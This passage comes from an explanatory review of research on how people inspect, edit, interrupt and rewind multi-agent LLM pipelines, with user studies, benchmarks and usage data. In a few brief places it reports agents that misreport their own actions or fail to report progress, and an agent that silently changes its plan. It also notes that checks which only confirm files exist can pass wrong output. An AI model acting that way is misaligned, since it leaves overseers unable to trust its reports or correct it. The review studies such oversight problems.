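A plan graph uses arrows to show which steps depend on each other, which isn't always clear in a list. The tuition plan could have ten branches, one for each university, that meet at the calculation step. Someone who changed one branch could see that the other nine didn't depend on it.

*How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes AMBIPOM, a prototype built around such graphs. Each box specifies a subtask, the agent that will do it, and the names of its inputs and outputs. The four available agents handle code, mathematics, web searches and everyday reasoning. An arrow carries a named output from one box to a matching input in another. Users can run one box at a time and inspect its output.

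They describe each change that a user can make along three axes:

- **Mode** is how the user expresses the change. A structural change edits the graph directly, while a semantic change is an instruction in words that the planner, a language model, carries out.
- **Scope** is how much of the plan the change covers. A global change can affect all of it, and a targeted change affects only the boxes that the user has selected.
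- **Level** is the size of the operation. Low-level edits add, change or delete a single box or arrow. High-level edits, such as merging several boxes or splitting one, combine many small edits.

Typing "compare only public universities" to change the whole tuition plan is a global semantic edit. Dragging an arrow to a different box is a low-level structural edit. Asking the model to split a box is a high-level structural edit. The model works out how to split it, and ordinary software applies the result.

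Targeted instructions follow a rule that can be written as:

P′ = planner(S₀, feedback) ⊕ (P₀ ∖ S₀)

Here P₀ is the current plan, S₀ is the part the user selected, and P₀ ∖ S₀ is everything else. The planner rewrites S₀ according to the feedback, and ⊕ joins the new part to the unchanged remainder to give the revised plan, P′. For global feedback, the rule is P′ = planner(P₀, feedback).

When the planner rewrites a selection, it gets only the selected boxes, the feedback, and a list of the inputs and outputs that connect the selection to the other boxes. It has to keep those connections the same. He, Kim and colleagues left out the rest of the plan because irrelevant details can lead the planner to break the required format.

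Suppose the extraction box in the tuition plan has an output called "programme fees", which the calculation box uses as its input. The user selects the extraction box and types "separate resident and out-of-state prices". The planner replaces that box with two boxes, whose outputs are "resident fees" and "out-of-state fees". Each new box makes sense on its own, but neither produces "programme fees". AMBIPOM would reject the revision because it leaves the calculation box without its input.

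The outcome could be worse if the names do match. The planner might keep the name "programme fees" and put both prices under it. The revision then passes the check, and the calculation box still averages everything it receives. A programme that costs residents $12,000 and everyone else $38,000 enters the ranking at $25,000, which no student pays.

### Easier editing without better plans

He, Kim and colleagues tested AMBIPOM on 13 people at an industrial research lab, most of whom used language models constantly. Each person corrected faulty plans for eight questions. They used a basic version with global feedback and low-level edits for four questions, and the full version, which added targeted feedback, merging and splitting, for the other four.

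| Measure | Basic version | Full version |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers | 71.2% | 63.5% |
| Essential steps in the plan (out of 3) | 2.90 | 2.81 |
| Mental effort of direct editing (out of 7) | 4.4 | 3.9 |
| Edits matched the user's intention (out of 7) | 6.4 | 6.2 |
| Minutes per task | 8.2 | 8.3 |

The advanced tools made editing feel easier but didn't improve the plans. With the tools, 33 of 52 tasks ended in correct answers, compared with 37 of 52 without them. That difference is too small to show that the tools did harm, but a large benefit should have shown up in the results.

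One pair of questions, about the average tuition "for resident students" at the top five universities on the East or West Coast, was very close to the running example. The graders accepted any plausible final figure, meaning one in the tens of thousands of dollars, as long as any formula shown was an average over five schools. They gave the plan one point each for choosing the universities, finding their tuition and averaging it. A participant could therefore have used out-of-state prices throughout and received full marks. The study shows whether people could assemble a working plan, butLittle can be learned from this question about whether they noticed the most important choice, between in-state and out-of-state tuition.

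Participants' reasons for choosing a tool explain the mixed results. Direct edits were predictable but laborious. Global feedback took little effort, but one participant compared it to rolling dice and worried that it could "blow up" the plan. Most people combined methods, using an instruction for a large change and then fixing details by hand. Of the 178 instructions they typed, 169 told the planner exactly what to do, such as splitting a box into a certain number of steps, while the other nine described a problem and left the solution to the model.

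Ten of the 13 participants inspected and cleaned up the plan before running it. The other three ran it early to see what would fail. Both approaches depend on users checking the work, and participants checked less as they tired. Many checked intermediate results carefully at first, then accepted plausible output in the second half of the session as they hurried to finish. Sessions lasted between 70 minutes and almost three hours. The size of the decline is unknown because He, Kim and colleagues observed participants but didn't count their checks.

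They also reported that trust rose from 3.6 to 5.5 out of 7. But the first figure is for trust in the accuracy of language models in general, and the second is for trust in AMBIPOM's automatic merging and splitting, so the two could differ even if nobody's trust changed. The decline in checking is more worrying, because each automatic edit gives the user something new to check.

### Why a local repair can make the whole plan worse

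People might have used the tools badly, so He, Kim and colleagues also tested how well a model revises plans when given clear instructions. They created 1,150 broken plans by damaging 200 correct ones in known ways, such as removing a step. Each broken plan came with a written instruction describing the repair.

They compared three main methods. The planner could regenerate the whole plan, regenerate only the selected part under the rule above, or write a sequence of small edits for software to apply one by one. For the arithmetic problems, they also ran the repaired plans to see whether the final answers were right.

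| Repair needed | Whole plan regenerated | Selected part regenerated | Sequence of edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a missing step | 86% | 13% | 27% |
| Correct a step's description | 86% | 90% | 91% |
| Assign a different agent | 86% | 80% | 86% |
| Merge consecutive steps | 86% | 86% | 37% |
| Merge parallel steps | 76% | 2% | 17% |
| Average | 84.0% | 54.5% | 55.3% |

The average accuracy for edit sequences is inflated because it excludes the 53 of 250 sequences for these problems that contained an invalid operation. Counting those as failures lowers the average to about 44%.

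Targeted revision worked well when the repair stayed inside the selection, such as correcting a step's description. It failed badly when the plan needed a new step or a merger of parallel steps. Those repairs tend to change how the selection connects to the rest of the plan, which the planner isn't given. Giving it the full plan as background, while still letting it rewrite only the selection, raised the average from 54.5% to 65.7%, so missing context explains only part of the gap.

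The planner also wasn't allowed to change the connections at the boundary, which is another possible cause. But when He, Kim and colleagues relaxed that restriction, accuracy fell to 18.7%, or 50.6% with the full plan as background. More revisions fitted into the plan, but fewer plans gave the right answer. This is plausibly because once a selected part can pass on something different, the boxes outside it need to change too, and the rule leaves them unchanged.

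The boundary check caught few of these errors. Across the 1,150 broken plans, only 28 targeted revisions failed it. Most of the repaired plans that gave wrong answers must have passed, like the tuition plan that averages two prices under the old name. The check confirms that each box receives the inputs it expects by name, which is much easier than confirming that the plan answers the question.

In a sequence of edits, each edit assumes that the earlier ones worked as intended, so one early mistake can spoil the rest. But the sequence also leaves a record that a user can inspect, while regeneration only produces a new plan.

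Local control is meant to protect the parts of a plan the user is happy with. In this test, both targeted revision and edit sequences left every step outside the target unchanged, apart from the revisions that failed outright. But regenerating the whole plan also left at least 97% of those steps unchanged for every type of repair. The fear that it would "blow up" the plan seems exaggerated on this evidence, although the user still has to find any step that did change. One participant asked for a visual comparison of the old and new plans. This would probably help more than a stricter limit on what the model may edit, because the user could give global feedback and still see every resulting change.

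Errors inserted on purpose may be easier to repair than errors a model makes itself, so He, Kim and colleagues also collected 51 faulty plans produced by an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. A stronger model played the user and gave feedback. Global feedback led to a correct answer for about 20 of the 51 plans, and targeted feedback did so for one. The faults were often spread across a plan, so no single selection covered them. The simulated user also had to find the faulty part before it could describe a repair, and it may have been worse at this than a person.

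The planner in AMBIPOM was GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and current models would probably make better repairs by every method. They also make fewer mistakes to begin with. Out of 200 plans, GPT-3.5 Turbo produced 51 faulty ones and 16 that the software couldn't read, while the newer GPT-5-mini produced five faulty ones. If this continues, adding preferences the model couldn't have known will become a more important reason to edit plans than correcting its errors.

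### Whether people notice a bad plan

Editing a plan only helps if the user can tell what is wrong with it. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this on 248 people, far more than in the studies of AMBIPOM, Cocoa or Magentic-UI. An agent carried out six everyday tasks in a simulated environment, including currency exchange, setting an alarm and planning a trip. Some participants could edit the agent's plan, some could check and change each action as it ran, some could do both, and some could do neither. Three of the six plans had flaws.

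The clearest benefit of editing came from a task with two currency transactions. The agent could perform only one action per step, but the plan put both transactions in the same step, so one of them never happened. The task always failed when people couldn't edit the plan, and succeeded in 10% to 13% of cases when they could. Most people missed the flaw, even though a tutorial had explained the one-action rule.

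Editing also damaged good plans. All three correct plans started with the top quality score of 5, but averaged between 4.3 and 4.8 after people edited them. On the alarm task, the success rate was 95% when everything was automatic and 75% when people edited the plan but not the actions.

| What participants could change | Tasks completed correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% |
| Actions only | 53% |
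| Plan only | 47% |
| Plan and actions | 56% |

He, Demartini and Gadiraju concluded that involving people during execution helps more consistently than involving them in planning. The evidence for this is fairly weak, because involving people during execution produced a statistically significant gain on only one task. In that task, the plan for a trip to Japan was correct, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request, an error that editing the plan couldn't have prevented. Having people check the agent's actions raised the success rate from 6% to 23%.

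They also tested whether working on a plan helped people judge when to trust it. They counted trust as calibrated if a participant trusted a fully correct plan or distrusted a flawed one. Trust was calibrated about 50% of the time in all four groups. Someone who trusted all six original plans without reading them would also have scored 50%. For the three tasks with flawed plans, between 3% and 27% of participants had calibrated trust, depending on the task and group. One participant wrote that they "mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)".

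The plans were neat and numbered, and they covered most of what the task required, which probably made them convincing. ChainBuddy's users similarly struggled to judge pipelines that a model had designed for them. Editing made people less confident in the plans, but it didn't help them tell which ones deserved less confidence. It also increased mental demand and frustration.

The agent ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, so its plans were worse than a current model's would be. The results are still relevant because editing made good plans worse, and as plans improve, a larger share of edits will be to plans that were already good.

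A more serious limitation is that each task had a fixed correct answer. The participants hadn't chosen the tasks and had no preferences about them. Most people who edited plans in Magentic-UI did so to add a preference, and the request for out-of-state prices is that kind of edit. Such an edit can't make the plan worse by the user's standard if the system carries it out properly. The study by He, Demartini and Gadiraju gives good reason to doubt that ordinary users will find technical flaws in a plan, but it doesn't test whether users can make a plan fit what they want.

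### Demonstrating a plan

People may find it hard to put such preferences into words, even for tasks they do often. *ALLOY* (Li, Ning and colleagues, 2025) lets the user do the task once in a web browser instead. While the user works, one model infers their goals from what they click and type, and another groups the actions into phases. A third combines these into a graph of subtasks, each with its own agent. The user can then edit the graph, run it, and adapt it to a similar task with an instruction such as "search for laptops instead of phones".

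A user could demonstrate the tuition search by opening one fee page and copying the out-of-state price. This shows a preference that the original request left out, but ALLOY still has to infer why the user chose that price. It might infer that the user wants the out-of-state price, the second price on the page, or the highest one. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their system mostly captures how people do something and leaves out much of the context that explains why.

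Twelve people aged 20 to 24 each tried three web tasks, one with ALLOY, one by prompting a single agent and one by building a graph by hand. They were satisfied with the first result in nine of 12 cases with ALLOY, seven with prompting and ten with hand-built graphs. Only four people did each combination of task and method, so these differences mean little. Participants found ALLOY less demanding than prompting on the two harder tasks. All 12 adapted their demonstrated workflow to a similar task within two attempts.

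ALLOY updated its graph in a side panel throughout the demonstration, so users could in theory have corrected a misunderstanding as soon as it appeared. Only two of the 12 participants noticed the graph changing. Participants said they wanted control over how the system built the graph, but they were busy doing the task, so showing them the plan earlier didn't help.

Before running the graph, users mostly fixed its structure, for example by letting two independent searches run in parallel. They usually noticed an individual agent's mistakes only after a run. In one case, a user saw in the final output that an agent had used the wrong departure details for a trip, and then corrected that agent's instructions.

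## Interrupting and redirecting a running pipeline

Users who miss a mistake in the plan may still catch it while the pipeline is running. To change course mid-run, they need to be able to see what the pipeline is doing, pause it at a safe point, edit a message or step, and restart from a saved state (a stored copy of the run) with the edit carried forward.

### Rewinding to step three of six

Suppose the tuition comparison has six steps. During the fifth, the user notices that the state universities look suspiciously cheap, pauses the run, and sees that step three copied in-state prices. The user returns to the checkpoint saved just before step three and adds the instruction "use out-of-state prices".

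| Step | Before the pause | After the rewind |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Search | Found ten fee pages | Result kept |
| 2. Download | Stored a copy of each page | Result kept |
| 3. Extract | Copied resident prices | Runs again with the new instruction |
| 4. Enquire | Emailed two universities that list no prices, asking what residents pay | The emails stay sent |
| 5. Calculate | Had begun averaging | Starts again from the new prices |
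| 6. Write | Had not started | Runs for the first time |

It is safer to pause between steps, because stopping halfway through step three, for example, could leave a half-finished table. Language models can also handle a correction badly if it arrives while they are still reasoning. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025) tested open-weight models on maths and coding problems and found that their performance often dropped substantially when they received an update partway through.

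The saved state has to cover more than the conversation. If step three wrote the wrong prices to a spreadsheet, deleting messages from the chat leaves those prices in the file. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that restoring a copy of the whole system recovered files and running programs when rewinding the chat did not. The server that runs the model can also keep traces of the abandoned attempt, because it stores intermediate calculations to avoid rereading the conversation from the start. In an audit of 63 cases, these traces changed a decision in 25, even though the deleted text was no longer in the request. Rebuilding the stored calculations fixed every case.

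A plain restore would also erase the correction, because the user typed it during step five and the saved state is from before step three. The software has to put the correction back in after the restore. Systems that let agents recover from their own mistakes do something similar. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores an agent's context and working environment together, but carries information from the failed attempt into the restart. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) gives the agent a rollback tool, which it can call, giving a reason, when its approach isn't working.

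### Effects outside the pipeline

The two emails in step four are a harder problem. The restored state predates them, so the pipeline has no record of sending them and may email both universities again. If a university then replies to the original email with the resident price, the pipeline could wrongly treat that as a reply to the new one.

*ACRFence* (2026) surveyed 12 major agent frameworks and found that none guaranteed that a tool call would take effect only once. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) distinguishes between undoing a stored fact, a partly finished task and an effect on the outside world, such as a payment. It found that systems rarely support undoing outside effects, which matters most because no repair inside the system can reverse them.

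Developers have a few partial remedies. The software can log outside effects and check the log after a restore, as ACRFence does, so that the pipeline at least has a record of the emails. It can also store a compensating action for each effect, such as cancelling a booking or sending a second email that withdraws the first, though the recipient may already have acted on the first. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that this works only if a compensating action exists and succeeds, and that someone still has to reconcile whatever has already reached an external service.

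A third option is to hold outside actions in a buffer until something has checked them. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that this reduced irreversible mistakes. But in the tuition example, step five may need the universities' replies, so holding the emails back would delay the whole run.

Most actions don't raise this problem. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that 0.8% of agents' actions were irreversible, based on a sample of nearly a million tool calls that developers' systems made with Anthropic's models. Longer runs are more likely to include an irreversible action, though. If such actions were spread evenly, a run of 100 actions would have a 55% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰). They are probably concentrated in certain kinds of work, so many runs would have none and others several.

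### Editing the messages between agents

In a multi-agent system, much of what a user might want to change is in the messages between agents. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) describes AGDebugger, a tool that lets developers edit these messages. It saves every agent's state before each message. The developer can pause the run, step through it one message at a time, write to one agent or all of them, or go back to an earlier message and change it. Each return to an earlier message starts a new branch, and a chart shows the branches side by side.

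The saved states are only what Epperson and colleagues call "good enough". For the agent that browses the web, AGDebugger records the page's address and how far down the agent had scrolled, but not what scripts on the page were doing or what had changed on the website's servers. The agent returns to roughly where it was and looks at the page again before it continues.

Fourteen researchers and graduate students with experience of language models tested AGDebugger. The test used two runs, 71 and 90 messages long, in which the Magentic-One team of agents had answered a research question wrongly. One question was how many at-bats the Yankee with the most walks in the 1977 season had that year.

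Six of the participants had 15 minutes per run to look for the errors. With AGDebugger, they spent about ten of those minutes reading before they tried an edit. Five of the six preferred it to a version without resets, but they described the errors equally well with both.

The other eight received a list of the known errors and had 30 minutes to steer one run to the right answer. They made 24 edits of three kinds:

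- **More specific instructions (14 edits).** One participant told the browsing agent to sort the batting table by walks and read the first row, instead of asking it to find the player.
- **Simpler instructions (5 edits).** Another cut a two-part request down to its first part, naming the player.
- **A different plan (5 edits).** Another suggested looking for a Python library of baseball statistics instead of searching the web.

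Only two of the eight participants reached the right answer, even though they had a list of what had gone wrong. Participants still rated the reset feature 4.9 out of 5, and several said that trying changes helped them understand the agents. That understanding may be enough for a developer who plans to fix the system later, but a user who wants a correct tuition table needs the edit to work.

Participants often couldn't tell whether an edit had worked. A model can respond differently to the same messages, so a better result might be luck. An edit late in a long conversation is also only a small part of what the model responds to. One participant resorted to capital letters to stop an agent from summarizing a whole page. Both successful participants had edited early messages, which makes sense because less text came before those edits, but two people are too few to establish a rule.

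Some edits failed because participants didn't know how the agents worked. For example, they asked the browsing agent to visit three websites when it could do only one thing per instruction. No participant changed an agent's settings, apparently for fear of breaking something. The participants were much more technical than most people who use agents, so ordinary users would probably find this kind of steering even harder.

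### Changing only the steps that remain

An agent may also change course without telling anyone, as the agent in the first tuition example did when it couldn't read a PDF and used a third-party website instead. *PLOVER* (Venkatesan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) argues that silent replanning leaves users unable to tell what changed or why. It also argues that typing a correction is a poor remedy, because it often makes an agent regenerate the whole task, including parts that were fine.

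Their system, Plover, operates ordinary desktop software by looking at screenshots and controlling the mouse and keyboard. Like Magentic-UI, it keeps an editable plan on the screen throughout the run. It treats the plan at any moment as two parts:

Pₜ = (Cₜ, Uₜ), with Cₜ₊₁ = Cₜ whenever the plan is revised

Cₜ is the list of completed steps and Uₜ is the list of remaining steps. A revision may change Uₜ but not Cₜ.

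Users can correct the run by editing a pending step, typing an instruction, or drawing on the screenshot to mark the right button or cell. A planner then proposes new pending steps and lists the changes, and the user can compare the old and new plans before approving. A timeline records each version of the plan and what prompted it.

Plover also checks for stalls. It treats a run as stuck only if the agent keeps repeating actions and the screen barely changes, because repetition alone might be a reasonable retry and a still screen might mean a page is loading. When a run is stuck, Plover marks the step as failed and proposes a recovery step with a short reason.

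Plover leaves completed steps unchanged, which protects good work but means that it corrects mistakes by adding new steps. In the tuition example, it would keep the faulty extraction in its history and add a step to replace the prices. This suits software that has no saved state to return to, but the wrong prices stay in the spreadsheet, and in anything built on it, until a later step corrects them.

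Venkatesan and colleagues evaluated Plover on 38 computer tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had failed in an earlier test. They first ran the tasks without human help, and 26 failed or only partly succeeded. They then reran those 26 with a person making corrections. Seventeen succeeded completely, six partly, and three still failed. The runs needed about two interventions each, and each correction took less than 30 seconds to give.

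These figures are close to a best case, as Venkatesan and colleagues acknowledge, because the paper's first author made the corrections. Some of the improvement may also have come from simply trying again. Twelve of the 38 supposed failures had succeeded on the unaided run, so rerunning the other 26 without help would have been a useful comparison.

Two of the three tasks that never recovered had started from a bad plan. The error spread through later steps into the history and the state of the screen, so no single correction could fix all of it. Plover worked much better on local problems, such as clicking the wrong menu.

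### Watching long runs and subagents

A person can follow one agent on a screen for a few minutes, but Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) built *AgentGUI* for people who run several agents for hours. It shows each agent as a worker at a desk in a cartoon office. Users can open a desk to see the agent's activity at different levels of detail, from a timeline to a full technical log. If an agent starts subagents, they appear beside its desk with their own logs.

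In AgentGUI, a message from the user interrupts the agent's current turn and redirects it. The user can instead change the task description, which the agent reads after finishing the turn, or hand a stalled task to a stronger model. AgentGUI can also save a desk, including its history and files, and restore it later.

Zhao and colleagues gave eight people questions about finished runs, such as how an agent had spent its time. Participants took 90 seconds per question on average with AgentGUI and 145 seconds with the standard viewer for the same agents. They also answered more questions correctly with AgentGUI (93% compared with 80%), although one very low score with the standard viewer accounts for some of that gap. Faster reading should help people intervene sooner, but nobody in the study steered a live agent, and Zhao and colleagues list this as future work.

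They did test an automated manager, a language model that audits an agent's work and sends it back with comments. The agents had to produce 15 files from a simulated patient's records. One audit raised completion from 44% to 78% for one small model, and from 92% to 98% for the largest. The scoring checked whether the files existed, so such a manager might flag a missing tuition table but pass one full of wrong prices.

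### Whether agents follow the correction

Stopping an agent only helps if it then does what the user wants. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 165 tasks on simulated websites, including a shop and a forum. The agent started work on an incomplete or mistaken request. About 60% of the way through, it received a message that added a requirement, corrected an error or withdrew a condition.

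Claude Opus 4.5 did best. It completed 91 of the 165 tasks (55%) when the message added a requirement, compared with 22 when no message arrived. The other five models completed between 23% and 44%. Agents made most of their progress within ten actions of the message, and those that failed often wrote much more text first.

These models date from 2025, and current ones would probably do better. Also, the main comparison is with runs that never received the missing detail, not runs that had it from the start. So some failures may have happened because the agents couldn't do the tasks anyway, rather than because they handled the corrections badly.

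### Working together throughout the run

A person may want to contribute throughout instead of stepping in once. In *Collaborative Gym*, Shao, Samuel and colleagues (2024) built a shared workspace in which a person and an agent can each act or send messages at any time. They used 2024 models to compare agents that collaborated this way with agents that worked alone. Ninety-nine people took part in 150 sessions, 50 for each of three tasks.

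| Task | Joint result preferred to the autonomous agent's | Satisfaction with the collaboration (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Planning a trip | 86% | 3.78 |
| Analysing a table of data | 74% | 4.06 |
| Writing a paper's section on related work | 66% | 3.06 |

The joint results had an advantage because the autonomous agent saw only the original request, while the collaborating agent also learned what the person wanted along the way. People may also favour work they helped to make. The comparison still supports the view that people leave important things out of their requests and can supply them during a run.

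Satisfaction was lowest for the writing task, where participants often had firm views about how to organize the papers and had to give step-by-step instructions. They also relied most on direct editing in this task. Across the three tasks, 21% to 32% of participants' actions changed the shared work directly, and the rest were mostly messages to the agent.

Shao and colleagues found communication failures in 65% of the sessions, such as agents that worked without reporting progress or summarized their own actions incorrectly. In 40%, agents lost track of the situation, for instance by ignoring earlier feedback. Agents failed at planning in 39%, failed to account for the limits of the tools in 28%, and failed to adapt to the person in 16%.

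Collaboration also made some agents less likely to finish. In tests with simulated users and a limit of 30 steps, Claude 3.5 Sonnet delivered a travel plan 99% of the time when working alone and 68% when collaborating. The collaborative rate rose to 94% when the agent first had to decide whether to act, send a message or wait. Real participants always got a result because they kept pushing the agent until it delivered one.

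Being able to step in at any moment seems to matter in itself. Professional travel planners and data analysts tried a version of the same agent that required them to take turns with it. For both tasks, 70% preferred the version without turns.

### How often people interrupt

Records of real use come mostly from coding. In Anthropic's data on Claude Code, people with about ten sessions of experience interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, where a turn is the work the agent does from a user's message until it next stops. More experienced users interrupted in about 9%. Newer users let the agent run without approval prompts in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%.

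Anthropic interprets this as users shifting from approving each action to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more correction. People who had bad experiences may have stopped using the tool, and would then be missing from the experienced group. Coding is also unusually easy to supervise, because people can run the code to see whether it works.

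People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Another 17% of interruptions were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and only 5% were because people changed their minds about the requirements.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) found a similar rate in independent data, a collection of almost 18,000 sessions from software developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent in about 4.5% of turns. In about 46% of turns, they objected after it had finished, by correcting it, rejecting its work or reporting a failure.

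Most turns leave little time to interrupt. The median turn in these sessions lasted about 20 seconds, and 90% took less than a minute and a half, so people lose almost nothing by waiting for the agent to finish. They lose much more by waiting in the rare turns that last close to an hour, but an average over all turns is weak evidence of what people do in those.

The two sources disagree about how often the agent stops to ask. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, especially on complex tasks. Baumann and colleagues found that it asked in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted. The studies covered different groups of users, and both used language models to label some of the behaviour, so it's unclear which result is more typical.

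A low interruption rate can mean that the agent is doing well or that nobody is watching. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, which suggests that the agents needed less help. Without a measure of success, the same fall could equally mean that people had stopped paying attention.

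### Noticing in time and knowing what to change

In the six-step example, pausing the run before step four would have prevented both emails. Noticing a problem that early is hard even for people who are paying attention. Before building the final version of Plover, Venkatesan and colleagues asked six people experienced with agents or automation to think aloud while using a prototype. Most struggled to tell whether the agent was making progress, especially when it repeated actions that barely changed the screen. They expected the system to detect obvious stalls itself.

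Understanding the task also seems to affect whether people can rescue a run. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and used a model to rate how well each user understood the task. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 4% of novices' sessions and 15% of experts' ended in success backed by firm evidence, such as passing tests. Novices gave up without producing any code in 19% of their troubled sessions, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

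Expertise here meant knowledge of the subject more than of programming. An accountant who knows exactly which rules a script must follow counts as an expert even without knowing the programming language. But part of the link may come from how expertise was measured, because the model's ratings were based partly on whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user. Someone who steers an agent well would therefore tend to get a higher rating, whatever they knew beforehand.

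## Intermediate results made for people to read and change

An accountant can use that knowledge to steer an agent only if the pipeline shows its choices in terms the accountant understands. Most intermediate results are hard to read because nobody designed them for people to read.

Sivaraman, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *More Than "Means to an End"*, illustrate the problem with a fictional cancer researcher, Art, who can't program. Art asks an AI system why some patients respond badly to a treatment. The system writes hundreds of lines of code to extract the hospital's records and train models, then reports a strong result. Art can't tell whether the effect is real or whether the system answered a slightly different question, so he spends weeks checking the code with data specialists.

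The code is a by-product that the system wrote to get the job done, not for Art to review. An intermediate artifact, by contrast, is designed for review. Sivaraman and colleagues define it as concise, understandable without technical training, and showing judgements that an expert in the subject can assess. They credit the underlying idea to Jeffrey Heer, who in 2019 described people and AI systems sharing editable, structured representations to reduce the effort of analysing data.

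In the tuition example, an intermediate artifact might be a table with one row per university, showing the resident price, the out-of-state price and which one the pipeline is about to use. The extraction script and the ten downloaded web pages are by-products.

A long pipeline could produce dozens of such tables, and few users would read them all. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest weighing three things when choosing where to place one:

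- **How an experienced person would do the task.** Someone comparing tuition by hand would probably write down the ten prices before averaging anything.
- **Where choices depend on social values or expert intuition.** Whether an "affordable" university is one with low prices or one with generous grants is a choice of this kind.
- **Where a different answer would change the question.** Out-of-state prices turn the report into a comparison for a different group of students.

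These criteria identify where human judgement matters, which isn't always where a pipeline is most likely to go wrong.

### Reviewing the questions behind a diagnosis

Doctors who treat a child with a head injury have to decide whether to order a CT scan, which can reveal a brain injury but exposes the child to radiation. Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Co-design for Clinical Prediction Models*, describe HACHI, a system that builds models to help with such decisions. Each model is a short list of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the child lost consciousness, and each question has a weight. An AI agent writes the list as follows:

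1. Extract key phrases from the notes that doctors and nurses wrote about each patient.
2. Find the phrases most associated with brain injury, and use them and general medical knowledge to propose questions.
3. Read every patient's notes and answer each proposed question.
4. Try each new question in place of an existing one, and keep the best if it improves the predictions.

The agent repeats the last three steps ten times. A team then reviews the questions, their weights, the answers for individual patients and the cases the model got wrong. For the brain-injury model, the team was a children's emergency doctor, a clinical data analyst and three data scientists. They started with notes from two hospital campuses on 400 children with a brain injury and 400 without.

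They scored each model by its AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with a brain injury a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient without one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 is perfect.

| Round | AUC | What the team noticed | What they changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | One question leaked the diagnosis, and another captured how doctors write notes | Removed patients who already had scan results, and reworded the questions |
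| 2 | 0.90 | Some weights contradicted medical knowledge | Required each weight to point in the direction a language model expected |
| 3 | 0.90 | The AUC was 0.93 at one campus and 0.71 at the other | Gave the two campuses equal weight |
| 4 | 0.91 | The AUC was 0.93 and 0.80 | Nothing further |

The leak came from a question about whether the patient had a "brain bleed". Doctors usually learn this from the scan, so the model was relying on the result of the scan it was supposed to help them decide whether to order. The team found that many of the children had arrived from other hospitals with a diagnosis. Another question was whether the notes mentioned the Glasgow Coma Scale, a score for consciousness, so the answer described what the doctor wrote rather than the patient's condition.

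Removing the leak lowered the AUC, so an agent that only tried to maximize the score would have had no reason to remove it. This is the study's best evidence for human review. The form of the intermediate result also matters, because someone who knows when doctors find out about a brain bleed can spot the leak in a list of five questions but might never find it in the code, which could be working as intended.

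The team found the gap between campuses by choosing to compare the two sites; nothing in the list of questions had revealed it. The data included three patients from the Oakland campus for every one from Mission Bay. Losing consciousness was a strong sign of brain injury at Oakland, a trauma centre that receives more severe cases, but not at Mission Bay. Weighting the two campuses equally improved the predictions at Mission Bay without making them worse at Oakland.

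A second team used HACHI to predict kidney injury after surgery. The team could see from the list that all ten questions were about the patient and none was about the operation, because the standard prompts covered only patient characteristics. Once the team added surgery to the prompts, the AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.70. More precise questions raised it to 0.73 in a third round, but on patients from a later period the second and third versions did about equally well (0.77 and 0.76).

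Each round of review took one to two hours, so four rounds took four to eight hours, or 20 to 40 person-hours if all five members attended every review. That seems reasonable for a model that may affect which children get a scan, but few people would spend that much time on a tuition table.

HACHI let clinicians inspect and understand the model much more than it let them redirect it. They couldn't edit a question themselves. Data scientists had to turn their comments into new prompts or code, and the agent then built a new list. The leak also entered when the team collected the notes, before HACHI had produced anything to review. Sivaraman and colleagues think showing when each note was written might have exposed the leak sooner.

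It is hard to say how much the list of questions contributed to the result. All five reviewers of the brain-injury model co-wrote the paper, no comparison team worked with the same data and time but without the list, and no one tested an agent instructed to look for leaks and compare campuses. The final model outperformed an established clinical rule (0.75) and a model based on a single round of brainstorming (0.88), but those differed from HACHI in many other ways. The reviewers could also see test results between rounds, which may have slightly inflated the later scores.

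Sivaraman and colleagues, some of whom worked on HACHI, write that no purely automated system would have decided to reweight the campuses. This seems too strong, since a developer could have told an agent in advance to reweight them. But a person would still have had to decide that equal performance mattered.

### A query that reads almost like a sentence

Tempo addresses the earlier stage at which HACHI's leak went unnoticed, extracting data from records. Data scientists usually do this in SQL, the standard language for querying databases, and even a simple question about events over time can take dozens of lines. Sivaraman, Buck and colleagues (2025), in *Tempo*, designed a shorter language for such questions. One of their examples is:

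`count {Diagnosis} from #now - 30 days to #now at every {Visit}`

In plain English, this means "at each visit, count the patient's diagnoses over the previous 30 days".

| Part of the query | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `count {Diagnosis}` | What to measure |
| `from #now - 30 days to #now` | The period to look at |
| `at every {Visit}` | When to take the measurement |

A doctor who has never programmed could look at this and ask why the period is 30 days. They could also ask whether diagnoses made during the visit should count, a question that can expose a leak.

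In *TempoQL*, Ma, Boyce and colleagues (2025) extended the language and added an AI assistant that translates requests into queries. They tested how well Gemini 2.5 Pro could write queries in both TempoQL and SQL by giving it 12 types of request, ten times each.

| Result | TempoQL | SQL |
|---|---|---|
| Correct data | 81.5% | 31.9% |
| Wrong data | 1.7% | 35.3% |
| Error, no data | 16.8% | 32.8% |

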